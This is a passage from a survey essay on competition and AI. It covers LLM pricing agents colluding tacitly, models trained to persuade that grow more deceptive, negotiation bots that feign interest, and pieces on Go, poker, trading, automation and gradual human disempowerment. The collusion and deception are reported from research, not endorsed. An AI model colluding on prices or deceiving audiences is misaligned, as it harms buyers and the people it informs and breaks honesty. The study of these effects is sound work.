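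GPT-4 reached the equilibrium in all three runs, after 30 rounds on average, when its opponent always played the equilibrium. Against the same opponent, GPT-4o reached it in two of three runs and GPT-4 Turbo in one. GPT-4 also reached it in all three runs against an opponent that made the best reply to the previous round.

In nine runs of 300 rounds, two GPT-4 agents competing against each other invested roughly the equilibrium amount but produced much less than the equilibrium quantity, sometimes only half as much. Average prices were from 10% to more than 80% above the equilibrium price, and profits were usually above the equilibrium level too.

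Deshpande and Jacobson conclude that the agents held back deliberately. Simple incompetence is unlikely, because the agents made the right investment decision and would have returned to equilibrium in about three rounds if both had switched to best replies at any point. But this doesn't establish that either agent feared retaliation, since two cautious agents that were satisfied with their current profits and rarely experimented would behave in much the same way.

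With five firms of different sizes, average prices were 12% to 32% above equilibrium across three runs. The four larger firms limited their output, while the smallest, with 5% of the market, produced more than its equilibrium amount and sometimes earned at least twice its equilibrium profit. When the experimenters made the two largest firms play best replies, the other agents also moved close to equilibrium, so the same model competed or showed restraint depending on its opponents.

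How agents compete depends on their instructions as well as their opponents. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) used the more recent Gemini Pro. When the prompt told agents to maximise profit in the current round and ignore the future, they made best replies and converged on the equilibrium. When it told them to maximise total profit over many rounds, they changed their moves slowly, and the result depended on where they started.

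One of their games is the example market with every price and quantity divided by eight, so we multiply its figures by eight here to match the example. Both agents began by selling 40. One cut its output to 32 and then to 30, the other followed, and by the fifth round both sold 30, which maximises their joint profit. When the experimenters made one firm sell 45 in the sixth round, its rival raised output to 40. When the first firm then cut back to 20, the rival returned to 30.

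Cooperation weakened near the known end of the game. One agent sold 36 in the ninth round and 42, its exact best reply, in the last. Reasoning backward from the last round would have ruled out restraint from the first, so these agents fell well short of what full rationality is supposed to require.

Yao and colleagues report few runs, and some of the cooperation came from the prompt. In their other game, two agents bid for shares of a resource that each values at 2. In equilibrium, both bid 0.5 and each earns 0.5, but if both bid 0.1, each earns 0.9. The prompt explained that everyone gains when bids fall together, and it told agents to match a low bid and punish a high one.

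These results are consistent with Kang's theorem, since restraint can also be an equilibrium when the game has no known end. The experiments differ in the horizon in the prompt and the equilibrium each experimenter used as a benchmark. Because owners write the prompts, they can still decide much of how hard their agents compete.

### Playing against a copy

Agents may also cooperate in games played only once, if each knows that the other is running the same model. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, tested 13 models in about 53,000 one-off games without communication, telling each agent that its counterparts were copies of itself. On their scale, −1 is the worst joint outcome, 0 is the worst equilibrium in which the players behave alike, and 1 is the best joint outcome.

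In two-player games, the two frontier models did well. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1 in five of the seven kinds of game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored close to 1 in four, but only 0.47 to 0.60 in the other three, including the prisoner's dilemma. The results of the other 11 models, all small open ones, varied widely from game to game.

A positive score in the prisoner's dilemma is surprising because it means agents sometimes chose a dominated strategy. With the payoffs from the previous section, a pair's score would equal the probability that each agent cooperates, so a score of 0.5 would mean cooperating half the time. Agents may have cooperated because they expected their copies to reason as they did, which would leave mutual cooperation and mutual defection as the only likely outcomes. The copy-matching program uses a similar idea, but it can check the other program's code and these agents couldn't.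 Since Sinishaw and colleagues told every agent that it faced a copy, their results can't separate this reasoning from a general habit of cooperating.

Agents can also "beat Nash" by playing a better Nash equilibrium. In the opening example, two players want to choose the same option but disagree about which. The baseline is the equilibrium in which both randomise, which gives them 1.2 each on average. If both choose A, they get 3 and 2, but this is also a Nash equilibrium. Reaching it is useful and consistent with the theory.

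Being alike can also hurt two players in games where they gain by choosing different actions. Several open models scored below −0.5 in such games because both copies of the model tended to pick the same action.

Agents did worse in larger groups. In games between two teams, with four to six agents in all, most open models scored below equilibrium in several kinds of game when each agent had two actions. With three actions, they did so in nearly all kinds. An agent in a team has to guess how several copies will divide themselves among the actions, rather than predict a single partner's choice. Sinishaw and colleagues left the two frontier models out of the team games because of the cost, so the result may not apply to the models that did best in pairs.

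### How a pricing program learns to punish

Many firms already let software set their prices. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), by Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari and colleagues, showed how such software could learn to keep prices high without anyone arranging it. The researchers put simple learning programs into a simulated market where firms sell similar but not identical products.

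The programs used a method called Q-learning. Each keeps a table with one number, Q, for every combination of last round's prices and the price it could set now. Q estimates the total profit that will follow, with later rounds counting for less. After each round, the program replaces the number it has just used with

(1 − α) × Q + α × (profit + δ × best Q available next round),

where α is the speed of learning and δ is the weight on next round's profit. At first the program sets prices mostly at random. Over time, it increasingly chooses the price with the highest Q.

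Nothing in the rule refers to rivals or punishment. But after hundreds of thousands of rounds, the programs charged well above the one-off equilibrium price. To find out what kept prices up, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its price in response, and both then gradually returned to their earlier prices. A price cut therefore brought one good round followed by several poor ones, much like the temporary price wars in the folk theorem. The programs could learn this because their tables include the previous round's prices, and a program with no record of past prices couldn't punish a rival.

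Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark and colleagues looked for the effect in real markets in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024). Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. No public record showed which stations used it, so the researchers inferred adoption from sudden changes in how a station set its prices. Stations without a local competitor earned no higher margins after adopting. Where two stations competed, margins didn't change if only one adopted but rose if both did, by 28% according to an early version of the paper. This pattern suggests weaker competition, because better predictions of demand alone should have raised margins at stations without competitors too. It doesn't show whether the programs had learned to punish price cuts or whether their designers had built that in.

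The simulated result is less robust than it first looked. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) note that it depends on how the programs explore, how they are tuned and whether both firms use the same one. They tested seven other learning programs in a more competitive market, where products are identical and the cheapest seller gets every customer. After ten million rounds, 25 of the 28 possible pairings had prices close to cost.

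Programs that learned only from their own results also learned slowly, typically taking about 600,000 rounds to settle. A firm that changed its price every minute would have needed more than a year, and few markets stay the same for that long.

### Language models as price setters

Language models don't need this training. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer started from this observation and thought that the earlier programs were limited by slow learning and the risk of being exploited by competitors. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), they gave models such as GPT-4 a record of past prices and a plain-language instruction to earn profits. The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and seemingly harmless changes to the instruction's wording affected how high the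 prices went.

Those experiments paired similar agents. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested agents that differed, as they probably would in practice. They mainly used DeepSeek-R1, an open model from early 2025, and confirmed the main pattern with GPT-5-mini. They made an agent patient or impatient by telling it in the prompt how far ahead to count profits.

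| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two impatient agents | about 0% |
| One patient and one impatient agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on past prices | 7% |
| One patient agent and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most of this fits the theory of repeated games. One impatient firm is enough to spoil an arrangement that relies on the threat of lower profits later. An agent that can't see its rival's prices can't reliably tell when to punish that rival.

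The rise with three sellers seems odd, since more rivals should make restraint harder. It may be partly because the competitive price is lower when there are more firms. In the example market, the price that maximises joint profit is always 60, which is 50% above the equilibrium price with two firms and 100% above it with three. Three agents can therefore achieve a smaller share of the possible increase and still end up a larger percentage above the equilibrium price. Three agents also took longer to coordinate than two.

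Differences in ability mattered much less. When Keppo and colleagues paired a larger version of the model with a smaller one, prices still ended up 21% above the competitive level. The larger model led by setting a high price, and the smaller one followed. In the tests with GPT-5-mini, the agents also responded to an explicit instruction to avoid collusion.

Bichler and colleagues give the best account of which design choices matter. They compared two ways of using a language model in the market with identical products. Full-record agents saw every past price, including the rival's, and set a new price each round. Summary agents saw only a summary of their own results and chose probabilities for a range of prices every 25 or 50 rounds. Buyers kept only 15% of the total gains from trade when two full-record agents competed, compared with 95% when two summary agents did.

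To find out which difference was responsible, Bichler and colleagues started with full-record agents in a market with differentiated products and changed one feature at a time. They ran each version five times. Having agents choose probabilities instead of a single price left prices at the monopoly level. Either hiding the rival's price or replacing the full record with a summary roughly halved the gap between the agents' prices and the one-off equilibrium. Making both changes lowered prices further, and the complete summary design reduced the gap to 13% of its size at monopoly prices.

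The agents' written notes fit this account. When agents saw the full record and the rival's prices, 96% to 99% of their notes discussed the rival, for example how to avoid a price war. When they saw summaries instead and the rival's prices were hidden, only 3% to 6% did. Such notes may not reflect how a model reached its decision, but here they match what the agents did.

The same explanation helps with the quantity games. An agent that sees total output can subtract its own to work out what a single rival produced, but not what each of several rivals produced. Yao and colleagues found that agents in larger groups cooperated when they saw each other's choices but behaved erratically when they saw only the total. An agent needs only the total to calculate its best reply in that game, so a player concerned only with best replies would not have needed to see the individual choices.

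Hiding prices isn't a reliable remedy, however. Bichler and colleagues also ran markets that mixed the two designs, using Gemini 3 Flash. In one run, a summary agent that updated every round and could see its rival's price faced a full-record agent. For the last 100 rounds, the full-record agent charged the highest price allowed. The summary agent matched that price in two-thirds of the rounds, splitting the profit, and went slightly below it in the rest, taking every customer. Over those 100 rounds, it earned about two-thirds of the total profit. When the summary agent couldn't see the rival's price, prices moved in cycles and were lower on average, but they stayed well above the competitive level. Each of these results comes from a single run.

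In the first of those markets, the full-record agent could have nearly doubled its profit in many rounds by slightly undercutting its rival, so its behaviour was far from a best reply in a one-off game. It might still be part of an equilibrium of the repeated game, but showing that would require testing whether another plan would have earned the agent more once its rival had responded. Bichler and colleagues do not claim to have found an equilibrium and refer instead to price regimes.

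An owner choosing between a summary agent and a full-record agent can't tell which is better without knowing what the rival will use. Over 2,000 rounds, summary agents took 71% to 72% of joint profits against four standard learning programs, mostly by undercutting them while they were still learning. A full-record agent can do very well against another full-record agent but can be exploited. One program, which used the rival's price to work out what every possible price would have earned, priced just below a full-record agent and took 71% of the profits. After about 200 rounds the agent stopped keeping its price high, and prices fell to roughly half the ceiling.

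### Training models to win

In the experiments so far, developers had trained the language models for general use, and only the instructions and information varied. Batu El and James Zou went further in *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) by training models to win over an audience. (Moloch, a god to whom people sacrificed children, has become a nickname for competition that makes everyone give up something they value.)

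El and Zou had small open models write sales pitches, election messages or social media posts, and had other language models act as the audience and choose between them. They trained the writers on the audience's reactions. In the results they highlight, a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% gain in social media engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. This happened even when the models were instructed to stay truthful.

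This can happen without the model intending it. If the audience can't check a claim, training rewards a persuasive falsehood as much as a persuasive truth. A writer willing to use both has more options, so an honest writer has one of the handicaps that Carlsmith listed. In the sales case, the extra deception provided a fairly modest advantage, but a seller with little slack might still need it.

These percentages don't show how common deception was before the training, so the rise of 188.6% could have started from a low level. A simulated audience may also be easier to fool than a human one, and real customers can stop buying from a seller who lies to them.

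In 2017, Mike Lewis and colleagues trained programs to negotiate over how to divide a set of objects. Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026) recount in *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies* that programs trained to maximise their reward developed deceptive tactics, such as feigning interest in a worthless object in order to "concede" it later.

Arumugam and colleagues try to prevent such results by changing what the training rewards. Their objective is

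payoff − a × exploitability − b × collusion − c × harm to others,

where a, b and c set the size of each penalty. Exploitability is how much hostile opponents gain at the agent's expense. Collusion is how often the agent joins in harmful coordination with a willing partner. They include the last two penalties because an equilibrium can itself be harmful, as a stable cartel is.

Researchers trained two small open models, Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen 3.5-4B, on five games that included auctions, negotiation and a simplified form of poker. In the poker game, the hostile test opponents gained no advantage over the best versions of both models. Training improved the models' safety scores in four of the five games. The opponents came from a fixed pool, so a cleverer one might still find a weakness.

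A penalty also fails if it is the same for every attempt, because this kind of training compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces the better ones. If two attempts earn 5 and 3, and both receive a penalty of 2, the first is still ahead by 2. Arumugam and colleagues therefore had to measure exploitability separately for each attempt.

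## Does automation leave human decision makers less room?

Powerful software may leave people less room to make their own decisions, though many still do so in fields where it is common. It can show everyone that a decision was a mistake, act before a person has time to think, or do a job so cheaply that firms stop employing people to do it.

### Fourth downs

An American football team gets four attempts, called downs, to move the ball ten yards. On the fourth, most teams kick, either at the goal for three points or far down the field so that the other team starts from a worse position. They can instead "go for it", using the last attempt to try to gain the remaining yards. If that fails, the other team gets the ball at that spot.

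*Do Firms Maximize?* (Romer 2006) tests the idea that competition leads firms to make the best choice, using football teams' decisions to kick or go for it on fourth down. Teams should have passed this test easily, because head coaches earned about $3 million a year, more than a fifth of them left their jobs each year, and everyone could see and copy what worked. Romer used records of 732 games to estimate how many points each field position was worth to a team, counting everything likely to follow, and then compared the value of kicking with the value of going for it. Teams went for it so rarely that he had to estimate their chances of success from third-down plays.

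Suppose a team faces fourth down two yards from the opponent's goal line. A kick is almost certain to score three points, while trying for a touchdown has about a three-in-seven chance of scoring seven, so the two choices yield the same immediate points on average. But if the touchdown attempt fails, the opponent has to start from its own two-yard line, a much worse position than it would usually get after either kind of score. Romer estimated that trying for the touchdown was better if the chance of success was above 18%, and that the attempt raised the team's chance of winning by about 3 percentage points. Yet teams kicked all nine times they were in this position early in the game.

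Across the first quarters of these games, going for it was better on average on 1,068 fourth downs, but teams kicked on 959 of them. Romer tested several possible explanations. Seven points raised the chance of winning 2.4 times as much as three did, so caution didn't justify settling for a sure three points. If coaches had known when an attempt was likely to fail, their rare attempts would have gone much better than average, but they didn't. If failure hurt a team's momentum, teams would have played worse than usual after a very bad play, and they didn't do that either.

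The average mistake lowered a team's chance of winning by about 0.8 percentage points. Correcting all of them would have added slightly more than one win every three seasons, so a coach had enough room to keep making them.

Coaches resisted the finding for years. Michael Lewis, who wrote a book about statistics in baseball, complained in an ESPN article that people in professional football found it easier to resist a useful idea than to rethink their old ones. The New York Times later ran a "4th Down Bot" that published the recommended choice in real time, but *What was lost?* reported no known evidence that coaches had changed their decisions since Romer's paper.

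Teams did eventually go for it more often on fourth down. League statistics show a little less than one attempt per game in 2017 and roughly one and a half by 2021. In February 2018 the Philadelphia Eagles won the Super Bowl after scoring a touchdown on fourth down from one yard out, a situation in which about half the teams in Romer's sample had kicked. By then many teams employed analysts, and a coach who kicked could expect questions from reporters who had seen the model's figures.

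The models probably made some kicks harder to justify, but convention had constrained coaches at least as tightly. Romer's analysis favoured going for it on 512 fourth downs in teams' own half of the field, and teams did so on seven. Coaches now have a respectable argument for an option they always had but hardly used. A team willing to go for it on fourth down can also accept falling just short on third. When kicking and going for it are nearly equal in value, a coach's knowledge of the players can still decide between them.

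### What a poker solver leaves open

Poker players train with solvers, programs that calculate an approximate equilibrium. A typical solver plays a hand against itself many times and shifts towards the actions that would have earned more, much like the no-regret learners in matching pennies.

Suppose there is $100 in the pot and one player bets another $100 on the last round. The bettor has either an unbeatable hand or nothing, and the opponent can beat only a bluff. The opponent must pay $100 for the chance to win $200, so calling breaks even if a third of the bets are bluffs. A bluff risks $100 to win $100, so it breaks even if the opponent folds half the time. At these equilibrium frequencies, as with penalty kicks, the opponent does equally well on average with either choice on any particular hand.

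A solver therefore rules out careless habits more than individual decisions. If a player folds 60% of the time, an opponent who notices can earn an average of $20 per bluff. But a player who knows a rival's weaknesses has good reason to depart from the solver's advice. Against someone who never bluffs, calling half the time, as the equilibrium prescribes, loses an average of $50 more per bet than always folding.

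Poker programs have also won while using moves that experts had dismissed. *Superhuman AI for Multiplayer Poker* (2019), by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, describes Pluribus, a program that beat professionals at six-player poker. Its play supported the common view that players should seldom enter a hand by just matching the minimum bet. But it often bet first in a round after only matching a bet in the previous one, which many players considered a beginner's error.

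### Go after AlphaGo

Historical records are much better for Go, a board game in which players surround territory with stones. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and other superhuman programs soon became widely available.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they used the program KataGo to estimate how much it reduced the player's chance of winning compared with the program's own choice. The quality of play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo appeared. Players also began to depart from all previously recorded games at an earlier move.

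The gap in quality between novel moves and other moves also shrank. Before AI, the first novel move in a game was about 0.6 percentage points worse than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards the gap was only about 0.1 points, perhaps because players had learned which traditions they could safely ignore.

Go players did more than memorise KataGo's moves. Shin and colleagues found that moves that differed from the program's choice improved similarly, as did replies to opponents who had just departed from the program's choice. Play also improved after move 20, by which point almost every game has reached a position that nobody has seen before. *Computers and chess masters* describes stronger evidence that AI caused the improvement. Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while players with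 access did.

As Go players have improved, their moves have also become more like the machines'. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a test in which a program similar to AlphaGo's successor replayed human games from the last 300 years. Its choices matched the human moves more often in later games, with a steep rise from 2017. This similarity need not make play simpler. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) finds that professionals, like the programs, now sustain positions in which more depends on how different parts of the board affect one another.

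*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) measured the variety of the first two moves in 118,348 human games since 1600. Variety was lowest in 2012, four years before AlphaGo's victory, and rose moderately when programs like AlphaGo arrived. The mix of openings changed quickly around 2018, then settled down again. Beheim associates the decline before 2012 with a change in the community from many small groups of players to a few large ones.

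A respected player could narrow the range of moves others chose just as abruptly as software could. In 1996 the great player Go Seigen criticised an eighth move that had become popular and had a respectable record, and it vanished from professional games shortly afterwards.

There is more evidence of narrowing in chess. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) compared groups of players on an online platform and found less variety in openings among groups that had used more AI feedback. That simple comparison can't show whether the feedback caused the difference. In *Mixture of Masters* (2026), 60% of the chess experts surveyed agreed that heavy reliance on AI had flattened differences in style, but the survey measured only their opinions.

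The findings about Go and chess can both be right, because players may agree more about the opening yet differ more once they leave the known sequences. Either way, a champion who relied on a surprising opening has lost some of that advantage, since an opponent can now check the opening with a program the night before the game.

### Races that people can't enter

When a share's price changes on one exchange, offers on other exchanges may briefly remain at the old price. The first trader to accept such an offer makes a profit, while the trader who posted it rushes to cancel. Economists call trading on these outdated prices latency arbitrage.

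Ordinary trading records show only the winner of such a race. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, used exchange messages, which also record failed attempts to trade or cancel. According to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*, they had 2.2 billion messages from the London Stock Exchange over 43 trading days in 2015.

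Aquilina and colleagues found about one race a minute for each share in the FTSE 100, an index of large British companies. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and they accounted for about a fifth of all trading. A person needs around a fifth of a second to react to a signal, at least 20,000 times as long. People can still choose the software and its limits, but they can't take part in the races.

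A fault can also do a lot of damage before anyone intervenes. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost about $440 million in 45 minutes because of a faulty program.

The average race is worth only about half the smallest amount by which a price can change. But Aquilina and colleagues estimate that together the races act like a tax of 0.5 basis points on trading, or about £5 on a trade of £100,000. Eliminating them would reduce investors' cost of trading by 17%, and about $5 billion a year is at stake in the world's stock markets.

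However, most investors keep their important choices. A pension fund that holds shares for ten years pays slightly more to trade, but it can still decide which companies to own. Six firms account for more than 80% of wins and losses in the races, so the pressure to be faster falls mainly on them.

The races also depend on a rule that people could change. Exchanges process orders one at a time, so being first by a millionth of a second matters. In 2015 Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed collecting orders over short intervals, such as a tenth of a second, and matching each batch at a single price. A tiny lead would then rarely matter, and traders would have to compete on price instead. But exchanges earn money by selling faster access, so they may have little reason to make the change themselves.

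### The automation trap

Firms may automate because their rivals do, even when they can see that this will hurt them all. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models this. In the model, a firm that automates reduces its costs, but the workers it lays off have less to spend, and other firms lose most of the resulting sales.

Suppose a worker costs 100 a year and an AI system can do the same job for 30, a saving of 70. The easiest job costs almost nothing extra to automate, and the cost rises steadily to 100 for the hardest. A displaced worker recovers 30% of the lost wage through a new job or benefits. Workers spend half their income on the products of this sector, so each automated job reduces the sector's sales by half of 70, or 35. (These proportions come from one of the paper's own illustrations.)

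If seven identical firms share the sector's sales equally, a firm that automates a job loses 5 in sales and costs its rivals the other 30. It therefore keeps automating until the next job would cost 65 to convert, which means automating 65% of its jobs. If the seven firms decided together, they would count the whole loss of 35 and stop at 35%. More generally, with N firms, a saving of s, a sales loss of ℓ and a hardest job that costs k to convert, each firm automates a share

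(s − ℓ/N)/k,

while the level that maximises their joint profit is (s − ℓ)/k. Both formulas apply when the answer lies between 0 and 1.

| Firms in the sector | Jobs automated | Gain in profit per original job | Workers' income per original job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 6.1 | 75.5 |
| 2 | 52.5% | 4.6 | 63.3 |
| 7 | 65% | 1.6 | 54.5 |
| Very many | 70% | 0 | 51.0 |

More competition leads to more automation and leaves both owners and workers with less. With very many firms, the owners' entire gain disappears.

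Rivals' layoffs reduce a firm's sales but don't change what it gains from automating its own jobs. The same level of automation is therefore a dominant strategy, best whatever the others do. This is a single-exit situation in Latsis's sense, even though each firm's profit depends heavily on its rivals. A firm that stopped at 35% while its six rivals automated 65% would give up 4.5 per original job, which it could afford only if it had enough slack.

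Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compare several remedies. A universal basic income raises a firm's sales by the same amount however much it automates, so it doesn't change the firm's decision. A tax on profits doesn't change it either, because the choice that maximises profit also maximises any fixed share of it. Giving workers a share of profits reduces automation somewhat, but in the seven-firm example, even giving them all the profits would reduce it only from 65% to about 61%.

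If retraining let displaced workers recover 65% of their wages instead of 30%, firms would automate slightly more, but the jointly best level of automation would rise from 35% to 52.5%, halving the gap between the two. If workers moved into better-paid jobs than before, firms would automate too little. In the basic model, only a tax on each automated job equal to the loss the firm imposes on others, which is 30 in the example, fully closes the gap.

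The paper also argues that firms can't solve the problem through voluntary agreements. That conclusion depends on firms choosing only once. If they chose again every year, could see each other's layoffs and could reverse their own, they could hold automation at 35% with the same kind of threat that restrained output in the two-firm market. This would work as long as they gave next year's profit at least half the weight of this year's. But firms can't easily rehire people they have dismissed, and it may be hard to tell which layoffs are due to AI.

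The size of the effect depends on where workers spend their money. If they spent only 1% of their income in the sector, the seven firms would automate 69.9% of jobs, when 69.3% would be best for them jointly. The remaining loss of spending would fall on other sectors, which the model leaves out. The basic model also counts only money incomes. Firms produce the same amount however much they automate, so prices fall when spending falls. The stated losses leave out the benefit of these lower prices to buyers.

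Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas report that the trap remains when they let wages adjust, new firms enter or AI raise output. As evidence that firms are moving this way, they cite the payments company Block, which cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026. Its chief executive said that AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary and that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. Such cases show that firms are replacing people, or say they are, but can't show that firms have automated beyond the jointly best level.

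### Gradual disempowerment

Workers who lose their jobs also lose some influence over employers, who no longer need their cooperation. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, extends this concern to society as a whole. Governments need people to pay taxes and serve in armies, firms need workers and customers, and culture needs people to create and share it. Like laws and elections, this dependence gives institutions a reason to serve people. If AI systems can fill these roles more cheaply, competition will push institutions to rely on people less, and the institutions may gradually stop serving human interests.

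Automation could leave human decision makers less room even if no AI system seizes power. Each decision to automate may look sensible to whoever makes it, and anyone who refuses risks falling behind those who don't. Automation in one part of society could also weaken human influence in another. For instance, a government that depends on automated firms for revenue may be less willing to regulate them on behalf of voters.

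Critics reply that people can keep power without being economically necessary. Pensioners do little paid work, but they own property and have considerable influence in elections. People whose AI systems faithfully served them could also use those systems to notice the danger and organise against it. This last argument is close to Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption, and if it holds, the freedom to choose one's delegate has some value.

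Kulveit and colleagues would answer that property and voting rights depend on a state that enforces them. Today's pensioners live in a state that still needs their children to work and pay taxes. Countries that rely mainly on oil revenue are a partial comparison, since their governments depend less on taxing citizens and are often less accountable to them. Norway is an exception, but it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether existing institutions could keep protecting people who had lost most of their bargaining power.

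The claim that those who resist automation will lose also depends on how harsh competition is. Badly run firms can survive for decades, which suggests that some institutions could keep employing people at a higher cost. That would slow automation, but might not stop it if each new generation of managers had less reason to resist.

### Measuring who can still decide

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, published by the research organisation RAND, propose tracking such changes through decisive coalitions. These are groups that can settle an outcome if their members agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any member would stop it from being decisive. The paper suggests measuring how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them.

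In a committee of five people that decides by majority vote, any three members can settle a question, and there are ten such groups of three. If AI systems take two of the seats, only one of the ten groups is all human. If they take a third seat, none is, and the AI systems can decide without any human support.

Moon and Boudreaux call this AI enfranchisement and describe two other ways people can lose influence. One is human disenfranchisement, in which fewer people take part, as when the committee shrinks from five people to three. The other is agenda control. If all five members keep their votes but a program draws up the shortlist, they cannot choose an option it leaves out, even if they all agree.

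The model's end state is a single minimal coalition that is decisive for every choice. Who belongs to that coalition matters as much as how many coalitions there are. A single AI system with complete control would fit this description, but so would a human dictator or a human committee that requires unanimity.

By these measures, a football coach who makes the final call on fourth down has as much choice as before the models were introduced, even if reporters criticise every departure from the models' recommendations. In a trading race, people cannot decide on individual trades in time, but regulators can still decide whether exchanges may run such races. The answer therefore depends a good deal on which decision one measures.

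People can also lose influence in ways that formal votes don't show. Five officials who approve every recommendation from an AI system without reading it still form the same coalitions as before. Moon and Boudreaux recommend minimum levels of human participation in areas such as government and the military, and regular checks on whether an organisation could take decisions back from its AI systems. To take them back, it would need to keep people who know how to make those decisions.

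## Are parties, states and AI developers forced onto the same course?

An organisation that wants to take decisions back from its AI systems has to consider whether it would lose too much ground to rivals that leave theirs in charge. Politicians, generals and the heads of AI companies all use some version of the argument that a rival will act anyway, so refusing would only mean losing. The strength of this argument depends on how much they would lose by refusing, which differs a good deal between elections, wars and the race to build AI.

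### Two candidates and the voter in the middle

Suppose voters' favourite policies lie evenly along a scale from 0 on the left to 100 on the right, and everyone votes for the candidate whose policy is closer to their own. If one candidate stands at 30 and the other at 60, voters below 45 choose the first, and the second wins with 55%. The first candidate would have won by standing at 50. A candidate at 50 beats a rival anywhere else and ties with one at 50. No other position ever does better, so a candidate who wants only to win can choose 50 without guessing what the rival will do.

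*Rational Choice Institutionalism* (Shepsle 2005) describes a Nash equilibrium in which two candidates both adopt the favourite policy of the median voter, who has as many voters to the left as to the right, and chance decides who wins. Harold Hotelling developed this reasoning in 1929 for shops choosing where to open along a street, and Anthony Downs applied it to political parties in 1957.

In the two-firm market, a firm that departs slightly from its best reply loses little profit. But in an election, a candidate who stands at 51 against a rival at 50 gets 49.5% of the vote and loses the election.

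The result depends on having only two candidates. If three stand at 50, each gets a third of the vote, but one who moves to 51 gets 49.5% while the others share the rest. The result also assumes that the candidates care only about winning and know where the median is. In the 1980s, Donald Wittman and Randall Calvert studied candidates who care about policy too. Suppose the left candidate wants the policy to be 0, the right one wants 100, and both know only that the median is equally likely to be anywhere from 40 to 60. In equilibrium they promise 40 and 60. If the left candidate moved to 42, their chance of winning would rise from 50% to 55%, but they would gain less by winning, and the average policy would shift from 50 to 50.1. A move to 38 would also shift the average to 50.1. Competition still moves these candidates a long way towards each other, and if the likely range of the median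 moved 5 points to the left, both would follow it.

Lee, Moretti and Butler (2004), in *Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?*, looked for this pull in the United States House of Representatives between 1946 and 1995. They measured members' voting with a score from 0 to 100 that Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal group, calculates from about 20 votes in each two-year Congress. They then compared districts that a Democrat had barely won with districts that a Democrat had barely lost. Luck largely decides races that close, so the two groups of districts should be alike in other ways, and they were alike on the characteristics that Lee and colleagues checked.

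In 915 races where the Democrat received between 48% and 52% of the vote, winning Democrats went on to score 47.6 points higher than winning Republicans. Similar districts therefore got very different representatives depending on which party narrowly won. Earlier studies had already rejected Downs's prediction that both candidates adopt the same policy, and this result also rules it out. Competition may still have caused partial convergence, since the two parties might have been even further apart without it.

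To test whether candidates moderate their policies when they are less likely to win, Lee and colleagues followed each district to its next election. Holding the seat raised a party's chance of winning again by 48 percentage points. If candidates ignored their chances and voted as they wished, a narrow Democratic win should raise the district's next score by 0.48 times the 47.6-point gap between the parties' scores, or about 22.8 points, because another Democrat was more likely to win. If candidates did respond to their chances, the increase should be larger, because a Democrat who held the seat could afford to be more liberal and a Republican challenger would have to move left. The actual increase was 21.2 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from 22.8, so there was no sign that weaker candidates moderated their policies. Lee and colleagues got the same result in each decade and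 with other measures of voting. Button (2018), in *A Replication of "Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?"*, repeated the study with newer methods and elections up to 2012, and reached the same conclusion.

One explanation is that voters don't believe promises of moderation. Alberto Alesina pointed out in 1988 that nothing in a one-off election makes a winner with strong views keep a moderate promise. Voters can foresee this, so the promise wins no votes. The candidates in the last example would then carry out policies at 0 and 100, whatever they had said. They can't gain from standing in the middle because they can't commit to it. Schelling's bargainers solved this problem by binding themselves.

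When elections repeat, a politician who wants to be re-elected may keep such promises to protect a reputation. But as in other repeated games, this is only one possible equilibrium. In another, nobody expects or offers any compromise. Lee and colleagues note that reputations should work well in the House, since members face election every two years, can serve any number of terms and vote in public. A party can occasionally make a firmer commitment. Shepsle mentions that a new Labour government in Britain surprised many people by making the Bank of England much more independent. After that decision in 1997, ministers no longer set interest rates, so voters didn't have to trust them to do it moderately.

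These findings don't show that politicians are free to follow their consciences. American candidates usually have to win their party's primary first, and Lee and colleagues allow that each nominee may represent that party's median voter. A candidate who resists the pull of the general election may therefore be responding to the primary instead. Also, in about two-thirds of cases the same person held the seat in both terms, and a politician with a voting record may find it awkward to change positions. Still, both parties kept winning close races with policies far from the middle, which they could do because their rivals departed from it too.

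### States that copy and states that don't

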